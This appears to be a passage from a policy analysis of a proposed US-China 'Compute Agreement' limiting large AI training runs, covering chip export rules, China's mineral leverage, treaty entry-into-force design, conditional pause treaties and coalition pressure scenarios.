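The rule covers companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives such a company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US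 AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch estimate that this threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100s.

A company that rented 750 H100s and ran them at 40 percent of their top speed would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the rule should keep Chinese developers from renting enough chips in one place for the largest training runs. But the company would reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, in about 39 days. The rule's threshold applies to a single data centre or a linked group, so the company might also rent fewer chips at each of several unconnected sites.

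The rule also covers chips already abroad if the data centre's owner starts renting them to a covered company. Owners who already rent to one have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

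The rule could hurt China a great deal. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, which reports these estimates, adds that the effect will depend on how thoroughly Washington enforces the rule.

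The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside its control, and it had supported a bill in Congress to extend its authority. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, cites both facts as signs of disagreement inside the government, along with the official statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule.

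### China's response and its hold over minerals

China's first response was angry. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted and said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

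Five days later, China made a concession by extending its suspension of a ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 January 2027. It had imposed the ban in December 2024 in retaliation for earlier chip controls, and suspended it a year later as part of a trade truce. The suspension was about to expire, so Beijing could have retaliated by letting it lapse. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) notes that the new date roughly matches the rest of the truce, including a pause on additional rare-earth controls that runs to 10 January 2027.

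Under the extension, China still requires exporters to obtain licences and forbids sales to the American military, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Hindustan Times, that Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next move on chips goes further.

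China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, which gives it more leverage over the United States than any American ally has. In 2025, its mineral controls helped make Washington back down in a trade war. That is good evidence that the United States will make concessions under pressure from China.

In 2025, however, Washington only pulled back from tariffs it had just raised. Accepting foreign inspectors and a cap on its companies for years would be a much larger concession. China also needs the threat for its disputes over tariffs, chips and Taiwan, so Beijing might not want to use it to get an AI agreement. Each time China uses the threat, American companies have more reason to find other suppliers.

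Minerals might be more useful as an offer. China now renews its suspensions for two months at a time, so American manufacturers cannot plan. Washington would value a guarantee that supply would continue for as long as both countries kept the Compute Agreement, and Beijing could withdraw the guarantee if the Americans left.

### What benefit sharing offers a laggard and a leader

Many proposals for AI treaties would share the technology's benefits with states that join. Claire Dennis and colleagues examined the idea in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. A country with advanced AI can share chips and other resources for building systems, access to finished systems, or some of the money made from them.

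For most countries this could be a good offer. A government with no frontier developer gives up little by accepting a limit on training runs, and in return it might get cheap access to AI for its hospitals and schools. MIRI's proposal would similarly let members use the coalition's computers for approved purposes. The ozone fund worked roughly this way.

China is a different kind of laggard. It has its own models and can afford computing power, but it cannot buy enough of the best chips. Relief from chip controls is probably the only benefit large enough to interest it, and this relief would also help it catch up. In the entry game, suppose more chips raised China's chance of winning a later race from 20 to 30 percent. The American chance would fall to 70 percent, and the value of racing to the United States would fall from 1.08 to about 0.95. The United States would then have less reason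 to break the agreement, but it would also be worse off if China broke it.

The November rule offers a way to reduce this danger. Washington could license Chinese companies to rent chips above the threshold in data centres outside China open to inspectors from both countries. Because the chips would stay outside China, their owner could switch them off if China broke the agreement. The president could presumably grant such licences under the existing rule, without waiting for Congress. Beijing might refuse to make concessions in return for relief from a restriction it considers illegitimate, but Chinese companies would get something they clearly want.

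A benefit for the leader is much harder to find. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a suggestion by Dennis and colleagues that sharing AI may appeal to leading states that want more of the world market. A country that supplies AI to a hundred others may keep them as customers. But the United States can already subsidise its exports without accepting a limit, so this is a reason to share AI but only a weak reason to join the Compute Agreement.

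The United States would gain most from restraint by China, which other countries cannot provide. They can offer smaller benefits, such as one set of safety tests that every member accepts, so that American companies would not have to repeat the tests in each market.

### What a review of 224 studies found about enforcement

Trade restrictions and payments might help to bring a state into a treaty, but drafters also want to know whether treaties with penalties work better. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) combined 224 earlier studies and found that the exceptions to this failure were treaties on trade and finance. In other fields, such as human rights, the environment and security, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to improve a treaty's results.

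Scholefield and colleagues use this finding to support trade incentives in an AI agreement. They point to a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues for an international body that would certify states whose AI rules met common standards. To be certified, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. If the United States and China both took part, most other countries would have a strong reason to follow.

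Hoffman's review is only moderate evidence for this plan. The studies measured what treaties achieved once made, so a negotiator cannot learn from them how to persuade a hold-out to join. States may also accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to obey, as one would expect from Downs and colleagues' argument. In that case, adding penalties to a treaty that a government dislikes would keep that government out rather than improve its behaviour.

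Trade agreements also have an advantage over an AI limit, because if one member raises its tariffs, the others can raise theirs by about as much and later lower them again. Members of an AI agreement can restrict trade with a state that secretly trains a forbidden model, but that state will still have the model. Drafters should probably include penalties anyway, since the review found nothing else in a treaty's design that helped, but they should not expect penalties to persuade the United States to sign.

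### The test ban, Kyoto and the power to block a treaty

An entry-into-force condition can reassure a state that it will not be bound before its rivals, but a badly chosen one can prevent the treaty from ever taking effect.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until it has been ratified by all 44 states on a list of those that had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. India objected to being on the list, and had said during the negotiations that it would not sign. Nine of these ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States and China, which both signed on the first day. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position.

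The condition gave every listed state a veto, so North Korea could keep the treaty from taking effect even if Washington and Beijing ratified together. Members have nonetheless built most of the planned network of monitoring stations, which has detected each of North Korea's tests. A treaty that is not in force can therefore produce a working monitoring system, although members cannot demand a visit to a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect.

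The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrial countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36 percent, so it could not block the protocol alone. But after it refused to ratify in 2001, the other industrial countries could not reach 55 percent without Russia, which had produced about 17 percent. Russia did not ratify until late 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The protocol took effect in February 2005.

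The Kyoto Protocol took effect without the United States, which still did not join. In 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that limited industrial countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries, and Kyoto set no limit for China. Kyoto also lacked the chemical weapons treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members, so American companies lost little when it took effect.

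A formula based on computing power would raise similar problems. If the Compute Agreement took effect only once states with 55 percent of the world's AI chips had joined, the United States could probably block it alone. If the threshold were 40 percent, the agreement might take effect without the United States, leaving China bound by a limit that its main rival had not accepted.

A better design would give different duties different starting conditions. Testing and incident reporting could begin once any twenty countries had ratified. The limit on training runs would begin only when the United States and China had both ratified. No third country could then delay the limit, and neither leading power would be bound by it before the other.

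### Starting with the two leaders

The MIRI draft begins with a council of the United States and China, which could later add states with particular influence over AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect most states to follow the two leaders, because they come to share the concern or because they want security and access to AI infrastructure.

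States that stayed out would face increasing pressure. Members would deny them advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and could ban imports of their AI services. The agreement would also forbid members' citizens from funding, teaching or otherwise helping banned research anywhere, so a developer could not avoid the ban by sending its researchers abroad. If an outside state still moved towards superintelligence, members could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks on the project, and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware.

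The last steps would raise serious legal problems, since a treaty cannot take away a non-member's rights, and the UN Charter generally forbids the use of force. But the plan's larger weakness is that it assumes the United States and China will join, while nearly all of its inducements are for other countries. Nobody could seize American or Chinese data centres without risking a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist yet and that the United States would give up its lead.

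They would reply that a complete text should be ready in case governments suddenly become frightened. That is a fair reason to write one, and a negotiation between two governments could move quickly. The plan also allows for gradual adoption, beginning with transparency and shared work on inspections. But governments would still need a motive to begin, which would have to come from a changed view of the danger or from an exchange, such as minerals for access to chips.

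Beijing might accept an American proposal of this kind because it would have an equal seat and a veto, and because it is currently losing the race it would be giving up. Washington might accept a Chinese one because it would involve no UN regulator. Each would probably be suspicious of anything the other proposed, so exchanging concessions on the same day would help. For instance, the first licences for rented chips could take effect on the day China declared its large data centres.

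A council of two would also look much like the "exclusive small circles" that China's UN ambassador criticised in his attack on Pax Silica. China could answer that complaint through the World AI Cooperation Organization. The council would set and enforce the limit, while the organisation would distribute supervised computing power and technical help to its members. The United States would not have to join the organisation, though it might object to China taking the credit.

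### Waiting for evidence of danger

A leading power might find it easier to accept a limit that does not apply yet. In 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory's *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which the United States, China and other signatories would pause dangerous training once AI came too close to escaping human control. The Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, took the idea from "if-then commitments", which scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had recommended for AI developers.

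Scholefield and colleagues proposed a more detailed version in 2025. Governments would set a compute threshold, and public AI safety institutes would test every model above it at agreed points during development. Testers would have access to each model's inner workings as well as its answers. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer stop. The treaty would ideally cover military models too.

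A treaty that requires companies to stop only when tests find a danger deals with Trump's objection about the American lead better than a fixed cap does, because American companies could keep going until then. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* argues that this approach also solves a timing problem, since experts disagree about whether dangerous systems are a few years or a decade away. A government that thinks the danger is remote should expect the treaty to restrict it little. China would get a promise that the United States would stop as well, without first having to accept a lower limit that kept it behind.

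If a test gave a worrying result, governments would have to decide whether a very valuable model was dangerous, using methods that nobody fully trusts. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also cite Luca Righetti's point that a model may do well on a test of dangerous knowledge but still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. A leader close to a breakthrough would have a strong incentive to call the evidence inconclusive.

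Supporters could answer that governments should agree on the tests before they know whose model will fail. Righetti suggests designing tests that would persuade a sceptic, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Governments could also require developers to show that a model was safe before continuing. These steps would make a refusal to pause harder to defend, but they would not remove the temptation to refuse.

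The treaty would also need inspectors at work long before the pause. If the United States and China began building an inspection system only when the danger was near, the pause would have to wait until the system was ready. So the commitment to pause can be conditional, but both countries would have to declare their data centres and admit inspectors whether or not the conditions had been met.

Chinese institutions would fit awkwardly into the testing scheme. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found no single official safety institute in China, but five bodies that together did roughly the same work. Beijing would have to choose one of them or set up a new one. Washington would then have to trust its results, because each country would probably let only its own institute examine its most sensitive models. The two institutes could build some trust by running the same tests on openly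 released models and comparing results. The treaty's proponents admitted in TIME, which published their original proposal, that getting China to accept and enforce the treaty would be a major challenge.

### Beginning without either leader

In September 2026 more than 20 leaders backed a Norwegian and Finnish call for independent safety tests before companies deploy new frontier models, and for international reporting of accidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help with verification and call states together when AI passed certain levels of capability, according to The Irish Times. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, like the one on climate change, and perhaps an institution for technical standards.

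A framework convention starts with general duties and leaves the details to later protocols. Scholefield and colleagues cite Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, who advise listing the planned protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them. Otherwise governments could join the framework but stay out of the more demanding protocols, as the United States did when it ratified the 1992 climate convention but not its Kyoto Protocol.

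Neither proposal would restrain the largest training runs if the United States and China stayed out. The states that joined might even harm their own companies, which would have to pay for tests that foreign competitors could skip. This objection probably rules out a compute limit on these terms.

Safety tests are different, because a coalition could require them for every product sold in its markets. The EU's AI Act already bars systems that break its rules from the EU market, wherever they were made. American and Chinese companies that wanted European or Asian customers would then submit to the tests even if their governments never joined. The tests would not cover a dangerous model that a company used only internally, but the coalition would gain inspectors, common standards and a record of accidents, which a later agreement could use.

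China could accept Singapore's idea more easily than the Nordic one. A convention negotiated by consensus in the UN is close to what China's ambassador asked for, while independent testing would open Chinese models to foreigners. The World AI Cooperation Organization might write technical guidelines or train officials under such a convention, and its members could belong to both. The current American administration, which opposes global regulation of AI, would probably reject either proposal. A later administration might accept a framework with loose duties, since the Senate has approved one before, but the protocol on training limits would still need another vote.

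### A coalition forms and the United States stays out

Suppose the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore bring the Compute Agreement into force while the United States refuses to join and China is still undecided. At first, very little changes for the United States. Its largest training runs continue, and the agreement's members were not close to matching them.

If the coalition persuaded China to join first, hoping that the United States would follow, it would make the United States less willing to join, because China's restraint would improve the American position. In the entry game, if that restraint raised the American chance of winning a prize worth 1.5 from 80 to 95 percent, the United States would be better off joining only if the risk of catastrophe were above about 30 percent, rather than about 17 percent. China would probably foresee this and refuse to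 be bound first.

So the coalition uses access to its markets as pressure, banning American AI services that have not passed its safety tests. An American developer that earns $40 billion a year, a quarter of it in the coalition's countries, could lose $10 billion a year. But it can keep that revenue by offering those customers a smaller, tested model while it trains larger ones at home. To put real pressure on the developer, the coalition would have to ban everything sold by any developer that broke the limit anywhere.

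That would be a much stronger measure, and the United States would respond strongly. According to The Vanguard USA, the November chip rule already lets Washington consider import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion of its controls. In the same month, the administration announced plans for new tariffs on its major trading partners. Many businesses in the coalition would also lose tools they rely on. American AI developers might still oppose joining, since membership would cost them far more than it cost the chemical industry.

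Other events could change the American calculation more than the coalition's penalties do.

| What happens | Effect on the American incentive to join |
|---|---|
| China accepts the limit first | Weaker, because the United States is more likely to win |
| The coalition bans untested AI services | Slightly stronger, but companies can sell a tested version |
| It bans every product of developers that exceed the limit | Stronger, but Washington would probably retaliate |
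| Allies stop supplying chips or chipmaking machines | Much stronger after a year or two, but allies are unlikely to do it |
| China bans mineral exports | Strong for a time, but more likely to produce a trade deal |
| Inspectors reliably find hidden training runs in trials | Stronger, because a common American objection loses force |
| A serious accident raises estimates of the danger | Stronger, though less so if China is already bound |
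| Congress limits large training runs at home | Much stronger, because joining would then mainly restrain others |

The coalition can influence some of the last three. It can pay for trials of inspection equipment and invite American engineers to try to defeat the equipment. It can also publish reliable reports of accidents, which American officials might take more seriously than warnings from campaigners. It has little influence over Congress, but a company that already has to pass the coalition's tests may prefer a similar American law to two different sets of rules.

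China's best move in this scenario is to ratify on the condition that the limit binds it only once the United States has ratified too. China would give up nothing while the United States delayed, and an American president could tell the Senate exactly what China would have to do once senators consented. The United States could make the same offer if China were holding out.
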